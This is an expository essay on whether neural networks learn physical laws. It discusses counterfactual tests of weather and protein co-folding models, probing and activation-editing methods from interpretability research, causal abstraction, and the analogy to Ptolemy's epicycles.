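In the first experiment, the term $\mathbf f$ warmed the tropical air by 0.1 °C a day. This comes close to changing the law, because the extra heating acts at every step. Winds near the heating followed the pattern that theory predicts, and waves spread into the middle latitudes over 20 days. The second experiment added a trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific. The forecast developed realistic storms in winter, but the same trough produced much weaker storms in summer.

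The third test is the most demanding. Hakim and Masanam created a dip in the pressure field at one level of the atmosphere and changed nothing else, so no wind accompanied it. In real weather outside the deep tropics, winds blow roughly along the contours of the pressure field because the pressure force nearly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation. After one hour, the forecast wind was blowing into the dip at about 5 metres per second. By three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise, and by six hours it ran almost parallel to the contours. In theory, a quarter turn at that latitude takes about nine hours. When they moved the dip to the equator, the wind turned more slowly, as it should.

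The last experiment placed weak low-pressure systems in the subtropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, and stronger ones became hurricanes. A disturbance that grew rapidly in moist air decayed in a run with all the moisture removed.

Hakim and Masanam describe the results as qualitatively, if not quantitatively, realistic, but they did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the results could reflect heuristics. Real storms weaken in dry air, so a rule linking moisture to growth could account for the dry hurricane. The turning wind is harder to explain with a heuristic, since the training data would contain few if any pressure dips without winds. Pangu-Weather consists of separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and the forecast jumped where one took over from another. This counts against a single underlying law, because networks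 that had all learned the same equations accurately would agree.

A model's response can also have the right direction but the wrong size. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared the part of the wind that balances the pressure field with the remainder. Two physics-based models reproduced the observed strength of both parts, but Pangu-Weather significantly underestimated them.

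Newer tests find large differences between networks. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four weather networks perfect values of one variable, such as temperature or wind, partway through a 60-day forecast and measured whether the other variables improved. The other variables improved in two general-purpose models, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed this kind of correction mostly fails. A graph-based model did worst, and its forecast became unstable in one setting.

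*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) changed an external condition, comparing AI climate models with the sea surface 2 or 4 °C warmer than observed. In a conventional climate model, air warms about as much as the sea surface over the ocean and more over land. Two AI models came fairly close to this, others did not reproduce the extra warming over land, and three underestimated the warming over the ocean. The models differed far more in this test than when given sea temperatures from the training and test periods.

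### Altered binding sites

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in it. Co-folding models are networks that predict the protein's shape and the drug's position together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether these models still place a molecule in its pocket after the features that hold it there are gone. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells.

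Researchers changed all 11 amino acids in contact with the ATP to glycine, the smallest amino acid; to phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water; or to amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. They simulated the forces between the atoms in detail to find out what physics implies.

| Amino acids in the pocket | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
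| Original | 0.61 | Bound, 0.2 to 2.2 Å from the true position |
| Glycine | 0.42 | Bound in the same way |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | Some shift the ATP, but two keep it wholly inside |
| Unlike the originals | 0.00 | Still in the original pocket |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the networks, because the ATP also stays bound much of the time in the simulation. The results of the other two changes are much stronger evidence against them. Several predictions had atoms of the protein and the ATP overlapping, which is physically impossible.

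Masters and colleagues repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its more confident predictions, 78 per cent placed the drug within 2 Å of its true position when the pocket was intact, and between 42 and 52 per cent still did after the changes, so the network did move the drug in a sizeable minority of cases. They also changed the binding molecule by adding methyl groups to glucose, which lowered its simulated chance of binding from 0.91 to 0.81 with one group and 0.06 with two. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually, and Boltz-1 hardly moved it. Chai-1 expelled it after the first group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response, although this was too early according to their own simulation.

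A convincing explanation is that most of these networks receive sequences of related proteins and known structures as templates, in addition to the protein's own sequence. Changing 11 amino acids leaves this extra input almost unchanged, so it still indicates a working pocket. The orbit network that receives a hundred past positions has the same problem, because most of its input describes the situation before the change.

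In *Peer Review File* (2025), one reviewer of the study pointed out that the networks were built for pairs known to bind, so it is unsurprising that they do not recognise pairs that don't. The same reviewer asked for an analysis of the networks' confidence, and Masters and colleagues replied with the figures above, which cover predictions with a confidence score over 80. Another reviewer wanted them to discuss only predictions that scored over 90. In reply to a question about physics-based methods, Masters and colleagues ran two quick ones on the same altered systems. One rated the pocket full of phenylalanine as binding ATP more strongly than the original pocket. The other, a docking program, placed several heavily modified molecules close to their original positions. Both methods started from structures that the networks had predicted, which may have left room for the molecule, but a program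 with approximate physics built in can still fail this test.

Results for Boltz-2, a newer network, are mixed. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled many thousands of its predictions for the enzyme p38α, which has two pockets. Boltz-2 puts the compound 4-FPP in the main pocket 99.97 per cent of the time. When Hasyim added a second drug that occupies the main pocket, 4-FPP moved to the other pocket in 99.99 per cent of cases, as it does in experiments. But the relevant structures were in the training data, and part of the protein that shifts by 1.5 to 2.5 Å in experiments moved by only 0.2 Å. Boltz-2 also gives chignolin, a tiny protein, a 0.0025 per cent chance of leaving its folded state, while experiments find it unfolded about 45 per cent of the time.

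Boltz-2 does better on changes that occur in patients. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns* tested how well it predicts how strongly drugs act on a group of enzymes, including versions with drug-resistance mutations. Its predictions correlated with the measurements at about 0.81, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used each drug's average strength. Boltz-2 predicted the effects of the mutations fairly well, but it underestimated how tightly strong binders bind and overestimated weak ones.

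### Inputs that nature does not produce

Some tests use inputs that are impossible or unknown in nature, such as an instantaneous collision, a winter pressure dip without wind, or an ATP pocket lined with eleven phenylalanines. A network's failure on such an input is evidence against it only if the law gives a definite answer for that input. Newton's law gives one for a planet that receives an instantaneous kick, because it determines the path from any position and velocity, however the planet acquired them.

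The network must also have enough information to find that answer. If only one position is recorded after the kick, the odd reading could equally be a measurement error, and a network trained on noisy data should discount it. Ten more positions would remove that ambiguity. The altered proteins are an intermediate case. The sequence specifies the change, but the other inputs contradict it, and a network that has to place the drug somewhere cannot predict that it doesn't bind. Masters and colleagues could reasonably reply that the network should at least place the drug outside the pocket.

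Another difficulty is that a heavily altered protein may not fold at all, and would then have no pocket for the drug. Masters and colleagues used AlphaFold 3 to predict the altered proteins without their drugs, and the shapes barely changed, but this is weak evidence that the real proteins would still fold. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made deliberately damaging changes to 200 proteins. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, with 40 per cent of the amino acids altered. ESMFold, which does not use related sequences, changed its predictions after far fewer alterations. This fits the explanation that related sequences keep AlphaFold 3's predictions from changing, though it is unknown whether ESMFold's new shapes are correct.

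Failures on real inputs avoid these difficulties. Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 natural proteins that switch to a different fold after known mutations, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept the original fold. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* reports that every model tested put the cancer drug zovegalisib in its target's ATP pocket, about 16 Å from where experiments find it. *Pearl* (2025) describes a similar error, in which both the newer network it presents and Boltz-2 put a coronavirus drug candidate in a pocket familiar from the training data. These cases show the same bias as the phenylalanine test, so strange inputs alone cannot explain it. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) reports that such networks also do worse on longer proteins, although the physics is the same at any length.

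How much a failure on an artificial protein matters also depends on the claim. Such a failure does not refute the claim that a network predicts the structures of natural proteins to within 2 Å. But protein designers use these networks to judge sequences that never evolved, and a pocket with eleven phenylalanines is a fair test of that use.

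## Physical quantities inside the network: readable or used

A network that correctly predicts the path of a kicked planet may have computed the planet's distance from the sun and the pull at that distance, or it may have interpolated between stored cases. The outputs could be the same either way. Activations can help settle which it did, but whether a researcher can read a physical quantity from them is a separate question from whether the network uses that quantity to reach its answer, because researchers can often read quantities that a network never uses.

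### Probing step by step

To look for the distance from the sun in an orbit network, a researcher freezes the network's weights and runs it on several thousand sequences of positions. At a chosen layer, each run produces a list of activations, $\mathbf h$. The researcher pairs each list with the planet's true distance $r$, which the simulator supplies, and fits a linear function

$$\hat r = \mathbf w \cdot \mathbf h + b$$

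by choosing the weights $\mathbf w$ and the constant $b$ that make the squared error smallest. The last step is to apply this function to orbits that played no part in the fitting. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average distance. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the average scores 0.

Researchers prefer linear probes because each unit in a network's next layer also starts from a weighted sum of activations, so a linear probe finds roughly what that layer could easily extract. For angles, researchers usually probe for the sine and cosine instead of the angle itself, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours.

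An $R^2$ score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the quantity varies. In the orbits that Liu and colleagues simulated, the distance has a standard deviation of about 0.63, so an $R^2$ of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06. At distance 1, an error of that size changes the calculated pull by about 11 per cent. At distance 0.1, reading 0.16 instead would understate the pull by more than half. A probe can also score fairly well by reading a related quantity. One that read only each planet's average orbital distance, not its current position, would score about 0.6.

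### When the input or the probe does the work

Belinkov's (2021) review *Probing Classifiers* describes a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on what the same probe could score if the network had not been trained.

Sometimes the input already contains the physical quantity being probed for. A planet's velocity, for example, is nearly a linear function of its recent positions. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with positions recorded at intervals of 0.2, the difference between the last two positions divided by the interval gives the velocity to within about 10 per cent, and a linear estimate from the last three gives it to within about 1 per cent. A linear probe would therefore find velocity in the raw input, so finding it in the activations as well is not evidence that the network learned it.

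An untrained network can make distance readable too, even though no linear function of the coordinates $x$ and $y$ gives it. Suppose one layer contains units that compute $\max(0,\; x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)$, each with its own angle $\theta$. If the angles are evenly spaced, sixteen units are enough to make the sum of their outputs proportional to the distance to within 1 per cent. Random weights do not give evenly spaced angles, but a layer with hundreds of units has some pointing in every direction, and the probe can weight them as needed. So researchers also run the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Belinkov reports that studies using this baseline found significant information even in random features.

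A probe's accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learns in training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared. The activations cannot reflect these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

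| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy but lost most of its selectivity, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

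*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has a single label in the control task, so a probe does best there by memorising labels. According to Belinkov, the same paper argues that researchers should use the most complex probe they can, to get the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That is reasonable for measuring information, but information is the wrong thing to measure for orbits, because the positions in the input already fix the distance exactly and no later layer can hold more information about it. A later layer can make the distance easier to extract, and a simple probe measures that better.

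A probe's controls have to match the shortcuts available to it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models partway through their written reasoning. It assigns random labels by position in the reasoning, because a probe could exploit position. With orbits, a researcher can prevent memorisation by holding out whole orbits instead of single positions. The larger danger is that a probe with a hidden layer could square and add the coordinates itself. Applying the same probe to the raw positions would reveal this.

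Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the quantity is readable. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where some property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the activations.

### Distance from the sun under Li's criteria

Li and colleagues, who define a world model as a representation of the state of whatever produces the data, turn these cautions into formal conditions. They start with a world $W$, here the sun and planet, and an observation function $\alpha$ that produces the input, here a list of positions. They split the network into two parts, $f_1$ from the input to a layer of activations and $f_2$ from those activations to the output. A world model is then a space $M$ with two functions, $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from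 the activations to $M$, such that

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

For distance, $\varphi_1$ measures the true distance in the simulated world and $g$ is the probe. For the equation to hold, observing the planet, running half the network and then applying the probe must give the same number as measuring the distance directly. In practice, Li and colleagues accept approximate agreement.

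Both functions must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones for $g$. Without this restriction, any function $g$ would qualify, since one could define $\varphi_1$ as its output. Distance meets the condition easily because it is a short formula in the planet's coordinates.

Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function computes it from the raw input. Velocity fails this condition because it is nearly linear in the positions. They take a subtler example from a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If a system's state consists of $n$ numbers, then $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity usually determine the whole state. A pendulum's state is two numbers, its angle and angular velocity, so five successive angles are usually enough. A network that receives only angles may therefore seem to have discovered velocity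 when the input already contained it.

Distance passes because it is not a linear function of the positions, but Li and colleagues also suggest comparing the network with a random function of the same size. This comparison matters for the sixteen units because, if a linear probe reads the distance equally well from an untrained copy, training did nothing notable to make the distance readable.

A world model is *emergent* if it is not a simple function of the output. The orbit network outputs the planet's next position, and the distance is not a linear function of that position, so the network's representation of the distance counts as emergent. It would be unsurprising to find the distance just before the output in a network trained to output it.

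The remaining condition is that the world model be *causal*. In the strongest version, $M$ fixes the output completely. Distance cannot do that, because two planets on opposite sides of the sun can be equally far from it and have different next positions. The weaker version requires $M$ to determine some aspect of the output. A suitable aspect is the pull that the prediction implies, which one can calculate from the predicted position $\hat{\mathbf r}_{n+1}$ and the two positions before it:

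$$\text{implied pull} = \frac{|\hat{\mathbf r}_{n+1} - 2\mathbf r_n + \mathbf r_{n-1}|}{0.2^2}$$

A planet on a circular orbit is at (1, 0) and will next be at (0.980, 0.199). If a researcher changes the network's internal value for the distance from 1 to 2, and the network uses that value as Newton's law requires, the implied pull should drop to a quarter and the predicted position should move outward to about (1.010, 0.199).

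These criteria require that the implied pull depend on the represented distance, but not that it weaken with the square of the distance. A network that applied an inverse-cube law to a correctly represented distance would satisfy them all. To test for the inverse-square law, a researcher has to edit the represented distance to many values and compare the implied pulls with $1/r^2$.

### Three ways to edit activations

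To overwrite the distance, a researcher moves the activations along the probe's own direction until the probe gives the new value $r'$:

$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h + (r' - \hat r)\,\frac{\mathbf w}{|\mathbf w|^2}$$

The rest of the network then runs on $\mathbf h'$. Everything perpendicular to $\mathbf w$ stays the same.

Swapping takes the new value from a second input. The researcher runs the network on a planet at distance 2, stores the activations of one component, and inserts them while the network processes a planet at distance 1. Chen and colleagues used swaps to find the components of their radar network that respond to speed. The researcher can also swap only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. The advantage over overwriting is that the network itself produced the inserted values.

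Deleting removes the variation along $\mathbf w$, so the activations for near and distant planets no longer differ in that direction. If the network depends on the distance stored there, its predictions should get worse, and by more than when the researcher deletes a random direction. This shows that the network needed something in that direction. To compare the network with the law value by value, the researcher can overwrite the stored distance instead.

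A failed edit is ambiguous in all three cases because a network may store several copies of the same quantity, and changing one leaves the others intact. Li and colleagues add that in transformers, later layers can read and write the same information again, so an effective edit may have to change several layers at once.

### A transformer that predicts an oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, applied probes and edits to transformers trained on the motion of a mass on a frictionless spring. They trained 25 small transformers on 5,000 sequences of positions and velocities. The mass's acceleration is $-\omega_0^2 x$, where $x$ is its position and $\omega_0$ is its oscillation frequency. The frequency and the time step $\Delta t$ varied between sequences and were not in the input, so a network had to infer them from the motion.

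With the state written as a column $\mathbf s = (x, v)$, the law is $\dot{\mathbf s} = \mathbf A \mathbf s$, where

$$\mathbf A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -\omega_0^2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues considered three methods for getting from one state to the next. A linear multistep method combines several past states and their rates of change, and depends on $\mathbf A\Delta t$. A Taylor expansion adds up a fixed number of powers of $\mathbf A\Delta t$, and they used the third power as its signature. The matrix exponential sums the whole infinite series and is the exact step map:

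$$\mathbf s_{n+1} = e^{\mathbf A\Delta t}\,\mathbf s_n, \qquad e^{\mathbf A\Delta t} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega_0\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega_0}\sin\omega_0\Delta t \\ -\omega_0\sin\omega_0\Delta t & \cos\omega_0\Delta t \end{pmatrix}$$

If a network uses one of these methods, the method's matrix should be readable from the network's activations, and networks that encode the matrix better should predict better. The matrix should also account for most of the variation in some layer's activations, and editing the encoded matrix should change the output predictably.

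| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score ($R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activations' variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the edit | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the edit in the last row, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a function from each matrix to the activations, then replaced a layer's activations with the function's output. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the data's average, and the errors were about ten times smaller than with the other two methods. Beating a constant guess is a weak test, but replacing a whole layer with values computed from four numbers is a severe edit.

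They also changed $\Delta t$ or $\omega_0$, recomputed the matrix and inserted the resulting activations, without changing the input sequence. For example, an oscillator with $\omega_0 = 1$ that is momentarily at rest at $x = 1$ will be at $\cos 1 = 0.54$ after a time step of 1. If the inserted activations come from the matrix for a time step of 2, a network that uses the matrix should predict $\cos 2 = -0.42$ instead. These edits worked best with the matrix exponential, even in the network whose activations the other two methods explained best.

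The other two methods score well on the probe, although the networks probably do not use them. At small time steps, the two off-diagonal entries of $\mathbf A\Delta t$ nearly equal those of the matrix exponential. When $\omega_0 = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$, for example, the upper right entry is 0.2 in $\mathbf A\Delta t$ and 0.199 in the exponential. The entries of the third power are much smaller but depend on the same frequency and time step. Kantamneni and colleagues made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and the other methods' probe scores were close to those in the real networks. An $R^2$ of 0.67 can therefore be a by-product of encoding the exponential.

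Kantamneni and colleagues provide good evidence that the networks use the exact step map, though they do not rule out other methods operating alongside it. The evidence that the networks have learned anything specific to springs is weaker, because the step map of every linear system of this kind is a matrix, which three successive states usually determine. A network that simply fitted a matrix to each sequence would contain the same four numbers. With friction added, the best probe score fell from 0.84 to 0.54 and the explained variation from 0.78 to 0.16, and the researchers advise caution about how general the finding is.

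A simpler experiment in the same work shows that the effect of an edit depends on how a network stores a quantity. The experiment used 25 transformers trained to infer the slope $w$ in $y = wx$ from examples. An attempt to set the slope to 0.5 by editing the networks succeeded fully in 4 of them and partly in 5. Some networks had stored something closer to $w^2$, which is the same for 0.5 and −0.5, and their outputs after the edit corresponded to both slopes.

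### Motion in a video model

V-JEPA 2 is a much larger network that Meta trained on video. Its encoder turns patches of video into activations, and its predictor uses these to forecast the activations of hidden or future patches. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of the encoder in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*.

The first experiment tested whether linear probes could tell possible videos from impossible ones, such as a video in which an object vanishes. The probes performed at chance until about a third of the way through the encoder, then jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent accuracy. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. The next experiment used 392 short videos of a ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds. Probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but could reliably read the direction only from about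 a third of the way through. The input may nearly supply the speed, since each token the encoder receives covers two consecutive frames.

Joseph and colleagues found no sign that the network stores the ball's velocity compactly and uses it in every calculation about the ball, as a conventional physics engine would. The activations that encode the direction of motion overlap with those that separate possible from impossible videos by 7 to 13 per cent, about what one would expect from randomly chosen sets of directions in activation space. The direction of motion is also spread across roughly 40 to 50 features, which they found by repeatedly fitting a probe, removing everything it could read, and fitting another to the remainder until the information was exhausted.

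This redundancy made direction hard to edit. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the encoded direction of every ball to 90 degrees and measured the result with a separate probe fitted to other videos. Without an edit, this probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target. Editing along the directions of one to five probes left an error above 50 degrees, and editing along the directions of twenty probes reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

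The paper describes this as causal control of direction, but the experiment does not show that V-JEPA 2 uses the direction information, because success was measured with another probe on the encoder's activations. A stronger test would pass the edited activations to the predictor and check whether it forecasts a ball rolling the new way. So far, the result shows only that a researcher can change what a probe can read from the activations.

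Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention between nearby patches, but only in the layers where direction becomes readable. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different patches.

| Blocked attention | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (accuracy, %) | Recognising still images (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
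| Nearby in both space and time | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

This is better causal evidence, because it disables part of the computation while barely affecting image recognition. It shows that both abilities depend on local comparisons of patches. Blocking attention to patches nearby in time reduced accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos to chance, while direction remained readable, so the network does not make that distinction simply by reading out direction.

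These findings are evidence against a compact, reusable set of physical variables in V-JEPA 2, but not in networks generally. Joseph and colleagues mention a transformer trained on simulated differential equations, in which edits along a few directions corresponded to recognisable physical phenomena.

### Edits that succeed for the wrong reason

An edit can change the output as predicted even if the network never uses the edited direction. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It arises when researchers search for a direction along which swapping activations has the desired effect.

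Suppose an activation $a$ equals the planet's distance, but no later layer responds to it. Another activation, $b$, is 0 for every ordinary input, although later layers would change the predicted pull if it were not. The network calculates the real pull by some other route. Now swap along the diagonal between $a$ and $b$, from a planet at distance 2 into a planet at distance 1:

$$(a, b) = (1, 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (1.5,\; 0.5)$$

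The swap has made $b$ non-zero, so the prediction changes as if the planet were farther away. But swapping $a$ alone has no effect, and neither does swapping $b$ alone, because $b$ is 0 for both planets. The apparent distance variable combines $a$, which the network ignores, with $b$, which can change the prediction but is normally 0. The same problem can occur with several directions at once.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. This narrows the problem but does not remove it, since *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features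 and so imitate a variable the researcher expected to find. In one language task, a more flexible map made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

The physical law provides a check here because it fixes the size of the change. In the example, $b$ becomes half the difference between the two distances, so swapping distance 1 for 2 and swapping 2 for 3 both set it to 0.5. If later layers respond only to $b$, both swaps weaken the pull by the same amount. Under Newton's law, the pull should drop by 0.75 in the first case and only 0.14 in the second. A researcher could miss the illusion by testing a single pair of distances, but would probably catch it by testing several.

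### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers can also use edits to test a complete algorithm as a description of the network. They pair the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's activations and check whether swaps in the network have the same effects as the matching swaps in the algorithm. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Because networks often spread a variable over many units, researchers first apply a reversible map, usually linear, to the activations.

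Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer can produce every output for some setting of its activations.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
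5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that performs the task is a causal abstraction of the network. Roughly, the activations still uniquely determine the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable from them and then return activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

For orbits with coordinates rounded to a fixed number of digits, this would mean that an accurate network matches a program that applies Newton's law. It would also match a program that fits an ellipse to past positions without calculating any force, if both programs give the same predictions. An unrestricted map therefore cannot show which program the network resembles.

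Their experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. In one task, a language model must complete a sentence about two people by naming the one who receives something. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible non-linear map to match an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and the swaps had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time. They could also match it to small trained models that never learned the task. Linear maps gave more sensible results, since their success rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did.

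One remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store quantities linearly, and some do not. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They argue that even a contrived map shows one sense in which a network implements an algorithm, because a researcher can use it to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think such a map lacks explanatory value. A good explanation predicts what the network will do with new inputs, and a map that relies on variables foreign to how the network works is unlikely to do that.

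Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their language-model map mostly failed on sentences with names that were not in its training examples. They call the theorem's map a form of extreme overfitting and agree that generalisation should matter. The reply is incomplete, however, because their maps did work on new sentences of the familiar kind. How different the new cases must be remains a matter of judgement.

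Geiger and colleagues also list three conditions for something inside a system to represent a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes address the first condition, and edits address the second. The third suggests a test that needs no edits, which is to check whether the network's ordinary mistakes follow from errors in its internal variables. If the activations of a network that predicts orbits encode a distance of 1.1 when the true distance is 1, its prediction should imply a pull about 17 per cent too weak.

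In an orbit testbed, a researcher could test generalisation by fitting the map using only planets within 2 units of the sun, then editing the distance to values between 2 and 3.6 and checking whether the implied pull follows $1/r^2$. She should repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network, because if the map succeeds there too, the result comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. Liu and colleagues trained their network on distances up to 3.6, so unfamiliar orbits would be an unlikely explanation for a failure between 2 and 3.6. Such a failure would suggest that the map had memorised its examples or that the network does not use a single distance variable across its range.

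## Accurate prediction from the wrong variables

A network may compute clear internal variables and use them in every prediction, but they may still not be the variables in the law. Similarly, in the second century Claudius Ptolemy predicted where the planets would appear in the sky from the sizes and speeds of circles around a stationary Earth. No planet moves on those circles, but astronomers were still using his method in the 16th century.

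### Ptolemy's circles

Mars usually drifts east against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves west for some weeks and then resumes its course. Ptolemy reproduced this loop by having the planet move around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a large circle, the deferent. To account for changes in speed, he placed the Earth slightly to one side of the deferent's centre. The epicycle's centre turns at a steady rate as seen from a point equally far on the other side, which historians call the equant.

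For an outer planet, the deferent is roughly the planet's own orbit and the epicycle is the Earth's. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum, in either order, of the arrow from the Earth to the sun and the arrow from the sun to Mars. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 10* (2025) shows that the epicycle's arrow stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean sun, an imaginary sun that moves at a constant rate. Ptolemy gave Mars an epicycle of 39.5 units on a deferent of 60, a ratio of 0.658, which is close to the actual ratio of the Earth's orbit to Mars's, 0.656.

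The predictions were decent but not excellent. The historian Owen Gingerich compared 16th-century almanacs with modern calculations of the planets' positions, and in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975) he reports errors for Mars as large as 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon. Tables based on Copernicus's model, which put the sun at the centre but kept circular motion, were nearly 5 degrees off for Mars in 1625.

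The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe checked the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems against his own observations, which Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* tabulates. On 10 August 1593, the Ptolemaic prediction for Mars was 5.3 degrees too far east and the Copernican one was 4.1 degrees too far west. In June 1591, the Copernican prediction was within half a degree, while the Ptolemaic one was off by 4 degrees. Ptolemy's predictions of the sun's position were usually more accurate than Copernicus's.

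Historians disagree about how much of the error in the predicted positions of Mars comes from the geometry. Voelkel and Gingerich calculated peak errors of almost 5 degrees even with the best possible values for the circles. A later recalculation puts the error within 1 degree and attributes their higher figure to a misplaced axis. If the recalculation is right, better values would have removed most of the error, and the wrong model would have predicted well for even longer.

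### The myth of the multiplying epicycles

Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard tables of late medieval Europe, and found a single epicycle for each outer planet, with almost all of Ptolemy's original values. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries. These agreed closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early 16th century, so Stoeffler was not using extra circles either. These findings contradict the popular story that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system collapsed under its own complexity. An edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave each planet 40 to 60 epicycles. Astronomers before 1450 recorded hardly any observations, so they had little reason to add epicycles.

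Copernicus's system wasn't simpler than Ptolemy's by this measure. Gingerich counts 18 circles in Copernicus's system and 15 in Ptolemy's, including only those that determine longitude, the position along the planets' path through the sky.

The myth that Ptolemaic astronomers kept adding epicycles persists in discussions of AI. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (The Transmitter, 2026) compares networks with these astronomers and attributes their precision to "stacking epicycles". The comparison is more worrying without the myth. Ptolemy's system was compact and stayed the same size for 1,400 years, so astronomers had no growing complexity to alert them that it was wrong.

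### Epicycles as a Fourier series

Astronomers like the story of stacked epicycles, Gingerich says, because it resembles a Fourier series, which writes a motion as a sum of steady oscillations. To see the connection, treat the plane of the orbit as the complex plane, so that one complex number $z$ gives a position. A body moving steadily round a circle of radius $R_0$ is then at $R_0e^{i\omega_0 t}$, where $\omega_0$ is its angular speed. Each epicycle adds another term, as *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) sets out:

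$$z(t) = R_0e^{i\omega_0 t} + R_1e^{i\omega_1 t} + R_2e^{i\omega_2 t} + \dots$$

For a path that repeats after a time $T$, the speeds are whole-number multiples of $2\pi/T$. The size and starting angle of circle number $k$ come from an average over the path:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T z(t)\,e^{-2\pi i k t/T}\,dt$$

The exponential turns the whole picture backwards at the speed of circle $k$. That circle then stands still, while all the others keep turning and average to zero.

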